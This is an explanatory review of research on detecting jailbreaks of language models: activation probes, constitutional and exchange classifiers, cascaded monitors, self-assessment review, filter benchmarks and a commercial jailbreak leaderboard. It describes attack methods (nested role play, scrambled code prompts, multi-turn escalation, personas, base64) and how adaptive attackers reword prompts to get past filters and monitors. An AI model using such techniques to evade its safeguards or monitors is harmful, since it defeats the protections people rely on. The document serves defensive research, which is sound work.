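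Wang and colleagues directly asked three of the models whether a prompt was harmful. The models were right at least 96% of the time, including on HarmBench, so they could make a distinction that the simple classifiers had failed to learn.

These requests had no jailbreak wrappers, and each classifier learned from only one harmful and one harmless dataset. More varied training data might help. But a detector trained on GoalFrameBench has a similar risk, because GPT-4.1 wrote most of its prompts from a limited set of originals.

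### Signs of a jailbreak in each layer

Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, looked for signs of jailbreaks in each layer of eight models. Within one layer, the activations form a three-dimensional table X, with one dimension each for the prompt n, the token position t and the activation k. They approximated this table as the sum of 20 simple patterns:

X[n, t, k] ≈ Σ aᵣ[n] × bᵣ[t] × cᵣ[k]

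where r runs from 1 to 20. For each pattern, a shows how strongly it appears in each prompt, b shows where in the prompt it appears, and c shows which activations it involves. This reduces a prompt to 20 numbers per layer, its values of a, and a small classifier uses them to identify jailbreaks.

The classifiers separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts well in all eight models, even in early layers. Early layers mostly represent surface properties of text, so the classifiers may be detecting typical jailbreak wording more than harmful intent.

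Kadali and Papalexakis also tested whether these signals could stop jailbreaks. They ran 100 jailbreaks and 100 harmless prompts on a version of Llama 3.1 8B without its safety behaviour. The system skipped any layer whose classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 0.7. A language model judged the replies, and people reviewed unclear cases.

Skipping whole layers blocked 78 of the 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal replies to 94 of the 100 harmless prompts. Skipping only attention, the part of each layer that relates tokens to each other, blocked 61 jailbreaks and preserved 92 normal replies. A jailbreak counted as blocked if the reply was harmless or if skipping layers made it incoherent, so these figures are not simple detection rates. Kadali and Papalexakis also give no result for the same jailbreaks without skipping, so some of the 78 may have failed anyway. Most of the 22 jailbreaks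 that still worked were personas or other role play.

The test prompts were probably not very different from the training prompts. Both sets of jailbreaks came from JailbreakHub, the training set through a public dataset and the test set directly, so near copies of one wrapper could appear in both, as they could in Hawkins and colleagues' test.

### A classifier with three outputs

A developer can also train a classifier to identify a prompt's goal and framing directly. *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal*, SecWest's announcement of a 2026 conference talk by Rajesh Khanna Bolloju, describes a classifier that predicts whether a prompt is harmful, what its goal is and what framing disguises that goal.

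Bolloju's team had no collection of attacks to train its classifier on, so it generated harmful prompts for many combinations of goal and framing and used an automated judge to check the labels. AI agents now continually attack the classifier with new combinations. The team adds confirmed misses and wrongly blocked harmless prompts to the training data. It deploys a new version only if the classifier still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives within a fixed limit.

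The announcement gives no error rates. A classifier first trained on artificial prompts could learn the generator's style, much as Wang and colleagues' classifiers learned the phrasing of their datasets. Retraining it on harmless prompts it wrongly blocked should correct some of those errors.

### Requests that depend on their context

Some prompts have no payload a system can cleanly remove. If a prompt asks for a scene in which a retired detective tells her niece how she solved a case, the forbidden information is part of the story. Without the detective's explanation, only a family visit remains, and a test payload about something else may make no sense there. Active monitoring could correctly find that the prompt is not a universal jailbreak and still miss a reply the publisher wanted to prevent.

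The 4.1% miss rate says little about such prompts, because Piet and colleagues had left single-purpose role-plays out of the dataset.

Methods that use activations do not need to split the prompt, but they cannot completely separate the goal from the framing. *Hiding in Plain Text* points out that many combinations of goal and framing make no sense, so knowing one gives some information about the other.

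Claims of permission, such as a user's claim to be the book's editor, are harder still, because separating the claim from the request does not show whether the claim is true.

In *Beyond the Prompt*, Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026) measured how well activations reveal requests nested in innocent-looking contexts. They studied diffusion language models, which start with a blank reply and fill in many positions at once, so the models have activations for the reply before writing any of it. They trained one classifier on the prompt's activations and another on the blank reply's activations, then combined the two scores.

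With the prompt classifier alone, 1.7% of automatically reworded requests succeeded against the model LLaDA 8B, compared with 23.3% of nested ones. Adding the second classifier reduced the success rate for nested requests to 14.4%, and the average success rate across all nine kinds of attack fell from 11.3% to 3.3%. But on another model, Dream 7B, 87.2% of nested requests succeeded with both classifiers, only slightly below the 88.9% with the prompt classifier alone. Most chatbots write one token at a time and have no such activations for the rest of the reply, so this second signal is not available for them.

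### Access to the model

Active monitoring is the only one of the tested methods that works without access to a model's internals.

| Method | Access needed | Preparation |
|---|---|---|
| Active monitoring | Prompts and replies | Ten test payloads, an extraction model, a moderation filter and a test model |
| JBShield | Activations | A small set of harmless, harmful and jailbreak prompts |
| FrameShield | Activations | Paired prompts, a trained two-part network and about 1,200 harmless prompts |
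| Layer skipping | Activations and control over how the model runs | Labelled prompts and a classifier for each layer |
| Prompt and blank-reply classifiers | Activations of a diffusion model | 2,048 labelled prompts |

A company that uses another developer's closed model could run a smaller open model on the same prompts and read the open model's activations instead. This might reveal a harmful request or a familiar framing, but it would not show how the closed model was responding to them.

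Active monitoring has a similar weakness when it tests wrappers on Mistral instead of the protected model. It could miss a wrapper that works only on the protected model, or raise an unnecessary alarm about one that works only on Mistral. Testing on the protected model would avoid both errors, but each suspicious prompt would require ten more replies from a model that may be much more expensive to run.

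## Judging the reply together with the prompt

Some prompts contain little that a classifier could flag before the model answers. If a user asks for the scene between the retired detective and her niece, the chatbot might write a harmless family visit or name the murderer, and only the reply shows which. An output classifier also doesn't need to work out how the wrapper worked, which is part of AWS's case for checking replies instead of decoding prompts.

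A classifier that reads only the reply can misjudge it. If a reader asks "Is the butler guilty?" and the chatbot answers "Yes", the answer gives away the ending of the publisher's novel, but an output classifier has no reasonable basis for blocking the word "Yes". If another reader asks for an example of a clichéd ending and gets "The butler did it", an output classifier might block the reply even though it reveals nothing about the novel. A classifier that sees the question and answer together can easily judge both cases.

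Anthropic has published more about this problem than most developers. It began with separate classifiers for prompts and replies, then replaced them with one that reads both.

### Classifiers trained from written rules

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described Anthropic's first system, which starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. The version for chemical weapons permits explanations of school chemistry but not information on acquiring restricted chemicals. A publisher's constitution might permit questions about the order of the books and restrict anything that identifies a murderer.

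The rules then guide the production of training data:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless replies.
2. Another model removes any replies that turned out to be refusals.
3. Software makes varied copies by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreak techniques. A model also invents new jailbreaks.
4. The developers fine-tune one language model to classify prompts and another to classify replies, adding a pool of ordinary harmless text to keep false alarms down.

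Developers can respond to a new danger by editing the rules and generating new data, without waiting to collect real attacks. The list of permitted content matters as much as the list of restricted content, because it supplies harmless examples close to the boundary.

### Stopping a reply partway

Users expect to read a reply as the model writes it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After each token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the reply.

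The system cannot resume a reply it has stopped, so the highest estimate so far matters more than the latest one. Sharma and colleagues therefore trained the classifier partly on a running maximum:

score after token t = max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ)

where p is the estimate at each token. If the first four estimates are 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.30, the scores are 0.02, 0.10, 0.70 and 0.70. With a threshold of 0.6, the reply ends at the third token, although the next estimate would have been low. Training only on the maximum can be unstable, since the classifier learns from one token at a time. Training therefore began with the separate estimates and shifted gradually to the maximum.

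### The results of the first system

The best-known results in Sharma and colleagues' 2025 paper come from two different sets of classifiers. To test a prototype, they invited 405 people to try to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people took an active part, and the attacks took an estimated 3,000 hours or more. None of the 113 reports described an attack that got answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail that a model without safeguards gave. Nine described attacks that succeeded on more than six questions, though many of the best-scoring attacks exploited weaknesses in the automatic grading more than in the classifiers.

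However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site. Refusing so many harmless requests makes it much easier to resist jailbreaks.

Tests of the same prototype show roughly how much each classifier contributed. In a random sample of the testers' prompts, 14% succeeded against the model's safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. Even a model without safety training gave a sufficiently harmful answer to only about 16% of these prompts, probably because testers had often changed the meaning of the questions while trying to disguise them.

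The practical version used smaller classifiers and a constitution that covered only chemical weapons. In an automated test, it cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. When Sharma and colleagues applied the improved method to the prototype's broader constitution, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. People did not spend thousands of hours attacking either of these later versions.

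### One classifier for the whole exchange

Further testing showed that some attackers could make a harmful exchange look harmless to classifiers that checked the prompt and the reply separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt, then checks the reply in batches of tokens as the model writes it, always with the prompt as context. They didn't need to train it specially, because Anthropic's existing input classifier also worked on whole exchanges.

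To compare the designs, Anthropic again paid people to look for universal jailbreaks, this time with eight questions. It counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 queries to the older design and 2 in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. Four of the attacks on the older design worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours to find, by the testers' own estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

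The rate of vulnerabilities found per query fell by roughly half, but the counts are small. If the two designs had been equally vulnerable and each discovery independent, testers would still have found two or fewer vulnerabilities in the exchange classifier about a quarter of the time.

The two designs also differed in the model they guarded and the size of the classifier. The older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the exchange classifier guarded Claude Opus 4. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, since earlier results suggested that the classifiers determine most of a system's resistance. The size of the classifier may matter more. In the older design, a small model checked the replies, whereas the exchange classifier was a version of the larger Claude Haiku 3.5. Some of the improvement could therefore come from using a more capable model, which is also why the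 new design cost 50% more to run.

### What disguise does to the answer

An attacker who disguises a conversation heavily enough to get past a classifier also makes the model's task harder. Cunningham and colleagues measured this with GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of the questions correctly without a disguise. Its accuracy dropped to 32.3% and 49% under two kinds of disguise that attackers had used.

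The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. The first disguise therefore removed about 85% of the model's advantage over guessing, and the other removed about half. This matters for judging whether a jailbreak succeeded, because a reply can be on topic, fluent and clearly forbidden but contain so many mistakes that it is of little use to the attacker.

The large difference between the two disguises is less reassuring, because it suggests that attackers could find others that do less damage to the quality of replies. Neither disguise tested produced replies that made sense only alongside the prompt, so the results don't show how much quality an attacker would lose by using one that did against an output classifier.

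### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the stronger classifier

A classifier that reads every token of every exchange uses a lot of computation, and most exchanges are plainly harmless. In a cascade, a classifier that needs little computation screens everything and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. The first classifier is allowed to raise many false alarms, because they use some extra computation but don't block anybody.

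If the cheap classifier costs c₁ per exchange, the stronger one costs c₂, and a share f of exchanges goes to the stronger one, then

average cost = c₁ + f × c₂

In Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage version, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second one and passed on about 10% of traffic to it. The average compute was therefore about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything. The first stage accounted for more than three quarters of this total, so reducing its compute was the obvious next step.

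The whole two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. Switching the second stage to a newer model with better engineering cut compute threefold by itself.

A cascade misses any jailbreak that either stage misses. If the first stage catches 95% of jailbreaks and the second catches 95% of those it receives, the system catches only about 90%. Cunningham and colleagues therefore set the first stage's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of known attacks.

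Testers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the same rate as for the single exchange classifier. None of the five got the model to answer all eight questions in enough detail. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks of this version, using automated tools and considerable effort. So a bounty in which nobody finds a universal jailbreak is weak evidence that none exists.

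By then, Anthropic had also replaced four of the bounty's eight questions, raised the top reward to $35,000 and given testers sample questions with the marking criteria.

### A probe on every token

For the final system, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the first stage with a probe. At each token t, it computes

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ is the list of the model's activations at that token, taken from every layer, and w and b are learned in training. The same formula as for the trained prompt classifiers turns this value into a probability of harm, but here the system applies it again after every token.

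A single token can produce a high value by accident. The training procedure therefore averages the latest M values, with M set to 16:

average at t = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose 15 tokens in a 16-token window have a value of −4 and one has a value of 8. The 8 alone would imply a probability of harm above 99.9%, but the average is −3.25, which implies about 4%. If all 16 tokens have a value of 2, the probability is 88%, so moderate but consistent evidence counts for more than one extreme value. Performance was worse with much shorter or longer windows. In deployment, the system instead uses a running average that gives more weight to recent tokens and requires storing only one number.

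The training labels create another difficulty. Each label describes a whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin innocently. Suppose two conversations start with the same question about the detective's village, and only one goes on to reveal the murderer. If every token counted equally, training would push the probe towards a probability of 50% for the shared opening, which is harmless in both. The solution is to weight each token's loss by

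weight at t = exp(average at t) / sum of exp(average) over all tokens

With averages of −4, −2 and 3, the last token gets more than 99% of the weight. The probe can therefore rate the opening of a harmful exchange as harmless with almost no increase in the loss. A single confident false alarm dominates the loss for a harmless exchange, which is appropriate because one flag would end the reply.

The probe requires very little computation. For an example model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations per layer, it needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

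Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on about 7,000 exchanges from testers whose work was not in the training data. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded, nearly as few as with a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, but the probe raised more false alarms on harmless scientific questions. The separate classifiers shared more errors with each other than with the probe, so combining a probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers.

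Anthropic also argues that attackers will find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activations than its replies. The 7,000 attacks don't test that claim, since nobody wrote them to fool a probe.

### The combined system

In the final version, the probe reads every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The decision then depends on both:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

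If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −5, the final score is −0.6, so a strongly negative classifier score can outweigh a moderately suspicious probe score.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5's real traffic throughout December 2025 in a "shadow" trial, which recorded what it would have blocked. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which was less than 1% of the exchanges the probe had passed on. Testers then spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak.

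| System | Model it guarded | High-risk vulnerabilities per million queries | Cost relative to the older design | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.7 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 8.9 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 8.8 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.1 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

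The clearest result is the lower cost. The final system costs about one-fortieth as much as the single exchange classifier, and Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

The final system's false alarm rate is about a third lower than the older design's in a like-for-like comparison. Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design and measured a refusal rate of 0.073% in production, compared with 0.05% for the final system. Anthropic reports a drop of 87% because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper's own test. The final system refused slightly more traffic than either of the two versions before it.

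The evidence suggests, but does not prove, that the three newer systems are more secure. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older design. If nothing else had changed between the tests, a gap that large in their favour would arise by chance about 4% or 5% of the time.

A flag rate also depends partly on how cautious the developer chooses to be. For Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, Anthropic set a larger "safety margin" than for earlier models. Its classifiers block more harmless and low-risk requests near the boundary so that Anthropic can be more confident they will catch dangerous ones.

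Even an excellent classifier gives no protection if the software around it fails. During the bounty for the first system, one apparent universal jailbreak exploited a programming error that let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged a reply. Filters can also be off, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

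### Probes in other companies' models

Google has also put probes into production. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes read only the prompt, but the paper raises a problem that also applies when judging the prompt and reply together. A probe that averages over a whole conversation can miss a short harmful passage if the conversation is long.

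One of Google's designs instead computes a weighted average over each run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. This helped probes trained on short prompts work better on long ones. Training directly on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much.

Google's cascade accepts the probe's verdict if the score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and sends only the prompts in between to a language model. In Anthropic's cascade, by contrast, the probe never blocks an exchange on its own. When the language model in Google's cascade judged about 8% of prompts, the cascade made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model did alone. A cascade could also outperform the language model at about a fiftieth of its cost, presumably because it used the language model much less often. Kramár and colleagues also report that their methods did not greatly reduce the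 success of attackers who adapted to the detector.

A more recent probe is designed to distinguish harmful requests from harmful replies. If a reader asks for the murderer's name and the chatbot declines, a label for the whole conversation doesn't show which part was the problem. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) divided conversations into chunks, each containing one request, action or explanation, and had a language model label each chunk. They trained a probe for Beam, a large model from their company, Reflection AI. The probe carries a memory from one token to the next, so its score for a reply can depend on the earlier request. The score should rise during a harmful request, fall if the model refuses and rise again if the model later starts to help.

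The probe caught 93.1% of harmful chunks, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%. Both were allowed to flag up to 5% of harmless conversations in a deliberately difficult set. That limit is a hundred times the flag rate of Anthropic's system, though ordinary traffic would probably produce fewer false alarms. Running the probe on an extra graphics chip reduced the model's output speed by only 0.6%.

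Alfano and colleagues also replayed a collection of attacks on Beam and estimated that the probe would cut their success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. This may be optimistic because the attackers had not been trying to get past the probe. An attack also counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any time before the reply ended, even though the user might already have read something harmful by then. Anthropic's test of its own probe used a similar rule for counting blocked attacks.

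### Blocking now or reviewing later

A detector that can stop a reply has to decide within a fraction of a second. *Undercurrent* (2026), a software package for running probes on live models, distinguishes inline probes, which can abort a reply, from asynchronous ones, which run without delaying it. Anthropic's 2025 safeguards plan for its more capable models also included both real-time classifiers and offline monitoring.

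Reviewing a conversation afterwards allows slower, more accurate analysis and can combine evidence from many conversations, but it cannot prevent the first harmful reply. A user who splits a forbidden task into harmless-looking parts, as some of the attackers in Cisco Talos's logs did, may never send a message worth blocking on its own.

Blocking also gives attackers information. Someone whose message is refused can change a few words and try again until the filter lets it through. A silent review gives no such feedback, and the provider can close the account later.

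False alarms also have different effects. A mistaken block interrupts a harmless user, while a mistaken flag in a later review takes up an analyst's time and exposes a private conversation to scrutiny. A review system can therefore tolerate more false alarms, provided it can sort them.

### A model that assesses its own conversations

Anthropic has used a new kind of review since June 2026. As Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, explain, the system adds a short instruction after each of Claude's replies, asking the model to assess the safety of the conversation. Claude then reports:

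- whether the conversation involves a potentially harmful request, and what kind of harm
- how urgently a person should review it
- whether Claude refused
- a one-sentence reason

This takes little extra computation because a language model stores its intermediate results for the earlier text while writing a reply, so it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token. A separate classifier would have to read the whole conversation from the beginning, but Claude has to process only the new instruction and write a short answer. The extra computation is less than 2%, according to an article on the Chinese news site Ifeng, *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审* (2026) ("Every chat must pass a secret review"). The user doesn't see the assessment, and it doesn't become part of the later conversation.

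On Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false positive rate of 1%. These figures measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so they don't account for misuse that both systems missed. Claude also learned the task from a stronger model's assessments, so it may miss the same kinds of misuse as that model.

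If 0.3% of conversations were harmful, only about one in five flags would be correct. Grouping the flags by customer makes them much more useful. A harmless customer with 2,000 conversations a day would have about 20 flagged, or 1%, while a customer who misused the model in 100 of 200 conversations would have about 79 flagged, or 40%.

This works less well if the mistakes fall mostly on certain customers. A company that tests software for security flaws might have harmless conversations flagged all day. Ifeng reports that administrators can list approved activities in the instruction so Claude doesn't flag them. Every night, the system groups the remaining flags by organisation, and accounts with several high-priority flags in one day go to Anthropic's safety team. In one case, the team found that a single customer had committed more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse,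 and it passed the evidence to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

Self-assessment seems to depend heavily on the model's ability. Among four models of different sizes, the smallest caught about 16% of violations and the largest 96%, at the same false positive rate. The models also caught nearly as many cases of fraud or cyberattacks when Anthropic left all examples of that kind out of the training data.

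The obvious objection is that the jailbreak may have just persuaded the model that assesses the conversation. O'Shei (2026), in *Claude self-assessment trades independence for context*, points out that a small moderation model may understand less, but the user hasn't spent the conversation talking it into a role. An assistant that has agreed to be the gossiping librarian might also assess the conversation as the librarian would.

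The 78% figure doesn't settle this, because potentially harmful conversations include those in which Claude refused. A more direct test would count only conversations in which a jailbreak worked. There is reason to expect some success even then, because Mariaccia and colleagues found that models often answer requests that they classify as harmful when asked to judge them. In that test, though, the models judged the requests in a separate conversation, where the wrapper hadn't already influenced them.

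Ifeng also reports that self-assessment, used as a real-time block, would have reduced attackers' success rate only from 79% to 54%. Attackers who can see which messages are blocked can keep rewording them, which is one reason Anthropic uses the assessments for later review. O'Shei suggests keeping independent controls as well. Anthropic does this, describing self-assessment as one additional layer of defence.

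Conversations can also be reviewed later only if somebody keeps them, and some business customers don't allow Anthropic to store theirs. In November 2026, the company began a public test of a service for these customers. As Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*, the service looks for misuse spread over many requests while the conversations stay in the customer's own cloud storage.

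## How complete systems perform under attack

Many tests of detectors leave out the model they protect. Xin and colleagues tested published jailbreak methods against models and filters together.

### 417 pairs of prompts

Xin and colleagues assembled their 417 pairs of harmful and harmless requests by merging five public benchmarks and removing requests that overlapped in meaning. The harmful requests cover ten categories, from malware to disinformation. They disguised these requests with ten published jailbreak methods and sent them to seven models: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and five downloadable models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They tested each model with eight or nine of the methods.

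They tested six filters:

- OpenAI's moderation service and Llama Guard, which classify harmful content
- Prompt Guard and InjecGuard, which look for injections and, in Prompt Guard's case, jailbreaks
- GradSafe, which calculates how a model's weights would have to change to make it answer "Sure", and looks for a pattern typical of jailbreaks
- o3, a general reasoning model from OpenAI, used as a judge

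For each filter, they recorded the share of prompts it flagged, the share of replies it flagged, and the pass rate, which is the share of attempts in which it flagged neither. GradSafe reads only prompts. GPT-4 separately judged whether each reply served the harmful goal.

The table gives pass rates for three of the methods. In TAP, a language model repeatedly rewrites the request. ReNeLLM rewrites the request and nests it in an innocent-looking task. CodeChameleon scrambles the request and presents it as a programming task that includes the key for unscrambling it.

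| Filter | TAP on Qwen2.5 7B | ReNeLLM on Vicuna 7B | CodeChameleon on GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 28% | 35% | 47% |
| Llama Guard | 9% | 5% | 21% |
| Prompt Guard | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| InjecGuard | 54% | 8% | 0% |
| GradSafe | 13% | 99% | 100% |
| o3 | 1% | 0% | 1% |

Some published results cannot be right. In one case, Prompt Guard flags 99% of prompts, yet 29% of attempts supposedly pass both of its checks. The three sets of results above are internally consistent.

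A pass rate is not a success rate, because a refusal also passes a filter. Without filters, GPT-4 judged 98% of the TAP attempts, 85% of the ReNeLLM attempts and 54% of the CodeChameleon attempts successful. If a share s of attempts succeeds against the model and a share p passes the filter, the share that does both is

at least max(0, s + p − 1) and at most min(s, p)

The range is narrow for TAP with Llama Guard, at 7% to 9%. For CodeChameleon with OpenAI's moderation service, it is 1% to 47%, so the published rates alone don't show how much protection the filter gave.

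### Why "at least one filter" overstates the protection

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every method they tested can be detected by at least one filter. But a developer has to choose a filter before knowing which method an attacker will use. GradSafe stopped 87% of TAP attempts, but only 1% of ReNeLLM attempts and no CodeChameleon attempts. InjecGuard did much better on ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon than on TAP.

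Their results on undisguised requests reveal another problem.

| Filter | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 77% | 5% |
| Llama Guard | 96% | 6% |
| Prompt Guard | 100% | 100% |
| InjecGuard | 47% | 6% |
| GradSafe | 97% | 12% |
| o3 | 99% | 14% |

In Xin and colleagues' test, Prompt Guard caught every harmful request because it flagged every prompt. When a comparison includes such a filter, at least one filter will catch almost any attack. Mariaccia and colleagues found that Prompt Guard flagged only 0.6% of plain harmless prompts, so the way Xin and colleagues used it may explain their result. Prompt Guard has separate labels for injections and jailbreaks, and Xin and colleagues may have counted either label as a detection.

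A developer could leave out Prompt Guard and block any request flagged by at least one of the other five filters. That would block at least 14% of these harmless requests, and up to 43% if no two filters flagged the same one.

The best single filter for catching attacks was o3, which let through at most 9% of attempts in any of the published results. It cost about one US cent per exchange and took about 260 times as long as Llama Guard. Its time was probably about seven seconds. The paper gives the times in seconds in one place and milliseconds in another, but only seconds are plausible for a reasoning model.

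Llama Guard best balanced detection against false positives. Its 96% detection rate is far above the roughly one-fifth of harmful prompts it caught in Young's test, probably because most requests in this test are openly harmful. Its false positive rate here is less certain, because the paper reports 6% but one of its charts shows 10%. All six filters would probably raise fewer false alarms in ordinary traffic.

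Some of the false alarms are clear mistakes, such as flagging a request for a tutorial on how bomb technology has developed over the decades. Others are debatable, since one supposedly harmless prompt asks for instructions for accessing a cash machine remotely, and it could be reasonable to block that as a precaution.

### When the prompt hides more than the reply

CodeChameleon uses an invented encoding that a filter has no decoder for. The results on GPT-4 Turbo show how much the model's reply can help with detection.

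| Filter | Prompts flagged | Replies flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 1% | 53% |
| Llama Guard | 39% | 77% |
| InjecGuard | 100% | 70% |
| o3 | 97% | 97% |

OpenAI's moderation service almost never flagged the scrambled request, but it flagged about half the replies. Llama Guard flagged 77% of the replies. GPT-4 judged only 54% of the attempts successful, so some of the replies Llama Guard flagged did not serve the attacker's goal.

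InjecGuard caught every harmful prompt in the unusual format but fewer than half of the harmful requests in plain English, so it was probably reacting to the format. The test included no harmless requests in that format, so there is no way to tell how many of those InjecGuard, or even o3, would have flagged.

Checking the reply doesn't always work better than checking the prompt. Xin and colleagues attribute the detection of Crescendo, which starts with innocent questions and escalates over several turns, to the final reply, which remains recognisably harmful. Yet in attacks on GPT-4o, Llama Guard flagged 95% of Crescendo inputs and only 11% of replies. Since 43% of the attempts succeeded, it caught at most about a quarter of the replies from successful attempts. o3 flagged 39% of the replies, so it could have caught most of the successful ones.

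### Attackers who take the filter into account

These methods were mostly designed to defeat a model without a filter. In a smaller test, Xin and colleagues let an automated attacker account for OpenAI's moderation service while attacking Mistral 7B. The attacker's success rate with the filter in place rose from 28.4% to 88.3%, compared with 97.6% without a filter.

The filter therefore lowered the success rate by about 69 percentage points when the attacker ignored it, but by only about 9 points when the attacker took it into account. Xin and colleagues emphasise that the filter still made attacks take more work. The average number of rounds per request rose from 2.0 to 3.4, a large relative increase but a small obstacle for an automated program. To stop such an attacker by limiting repeated attempts, a provider would have to act after very few of them.

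This preliminary test covered one attack method, one model and one filter, which was among the weaker filters at catching plain harmful requests. A stronger filter might block more of these attacks. Still, the low success rates of attacks not designed to evade a filter are a poor guide to what a determined attacker could achieve.

### FAR.AI's leaderboard

All the models in that study are now old, and Xin and colleagues attached the filters themselves. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, tests commercial models as their developers offer them to paying customers. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) compared four such services in July 2026. An outsider can't tell whether a refusal came from the model's training or from a hidden filter, so the results describe each system as a whole.

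The team collected 67 building blocks for jailbreaks from papers, code repositories and online forums. These were 23 ways to frame a request, 21 additions such as personas and false claims of authority, 17 transformations such as base64, and 6 follow-up messages. Each jailbreak combined one framing with blocks of other types, and used at most one transformation because models often could not read text with several. A program assembled 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester chose another 500.

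The payloads were 360 harmful requests, with 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Half were detailed technical requests, and half were simpler requests with an obvious harmful purpose. To save money, the team tested the combinations in stages, separately for each model and domain:

1. Each combination first faced 8 requests in the domain and had to work on at least 4.
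2. Those that passed faced 24 new requests and had to work on at least 12.
3. The survivors faced all 72 requests. A combination that worked on at least 54 of them (75%) counted as a universal jailbreak.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 chosen by the tester | Estimated cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
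| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The tester's experience made a large difference. On Grok 4.5, 77% of the combinations the tester chose were universal jailbreaks, compared with 6.3% of the random ones. But the improvement was mostly in domains where random combinations already worked, so the tester seems to have exploited the same weaknesses more effectively rather than found new ones.

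The costs are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's software. They are more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a real attacker would spend. The $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound because the team found no universal jailbreak whose cost it could measure.

According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, $58 was enough to develop an attack on Grok 4.5 that worked in every domain. The technical report supports a narrower claim, because a jailbreak had to reach 75% in only one domain to count, and most of those found at random did so in only one. Even the tester's 500 combinations included no universal jailbreak for biology on Grok 4.5, though ten had worked on its predecessor, Grok 4.3.

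### How much a result of zero shows

Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random combinations suggests, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 0.3% of all combinations would work. But there are more than 100 million combinations, so 0.3% could still be 300,000 universal jailbreaks. The 500 chosen combinations are stronger evidence because the same set was so effective against Grok and Gemini.

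Errors in scoring could also hide some successes. GPT-5.4 mini rated how far each reply complied with the request, whether it was relevant and how much of the expected harmful detail it contained. Compared with human labels on 600 replies, this method missed 23.6% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes. If those errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak with a true success rate s would have a measured rate of

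0.764 × s + 0.023 × (1 − s)

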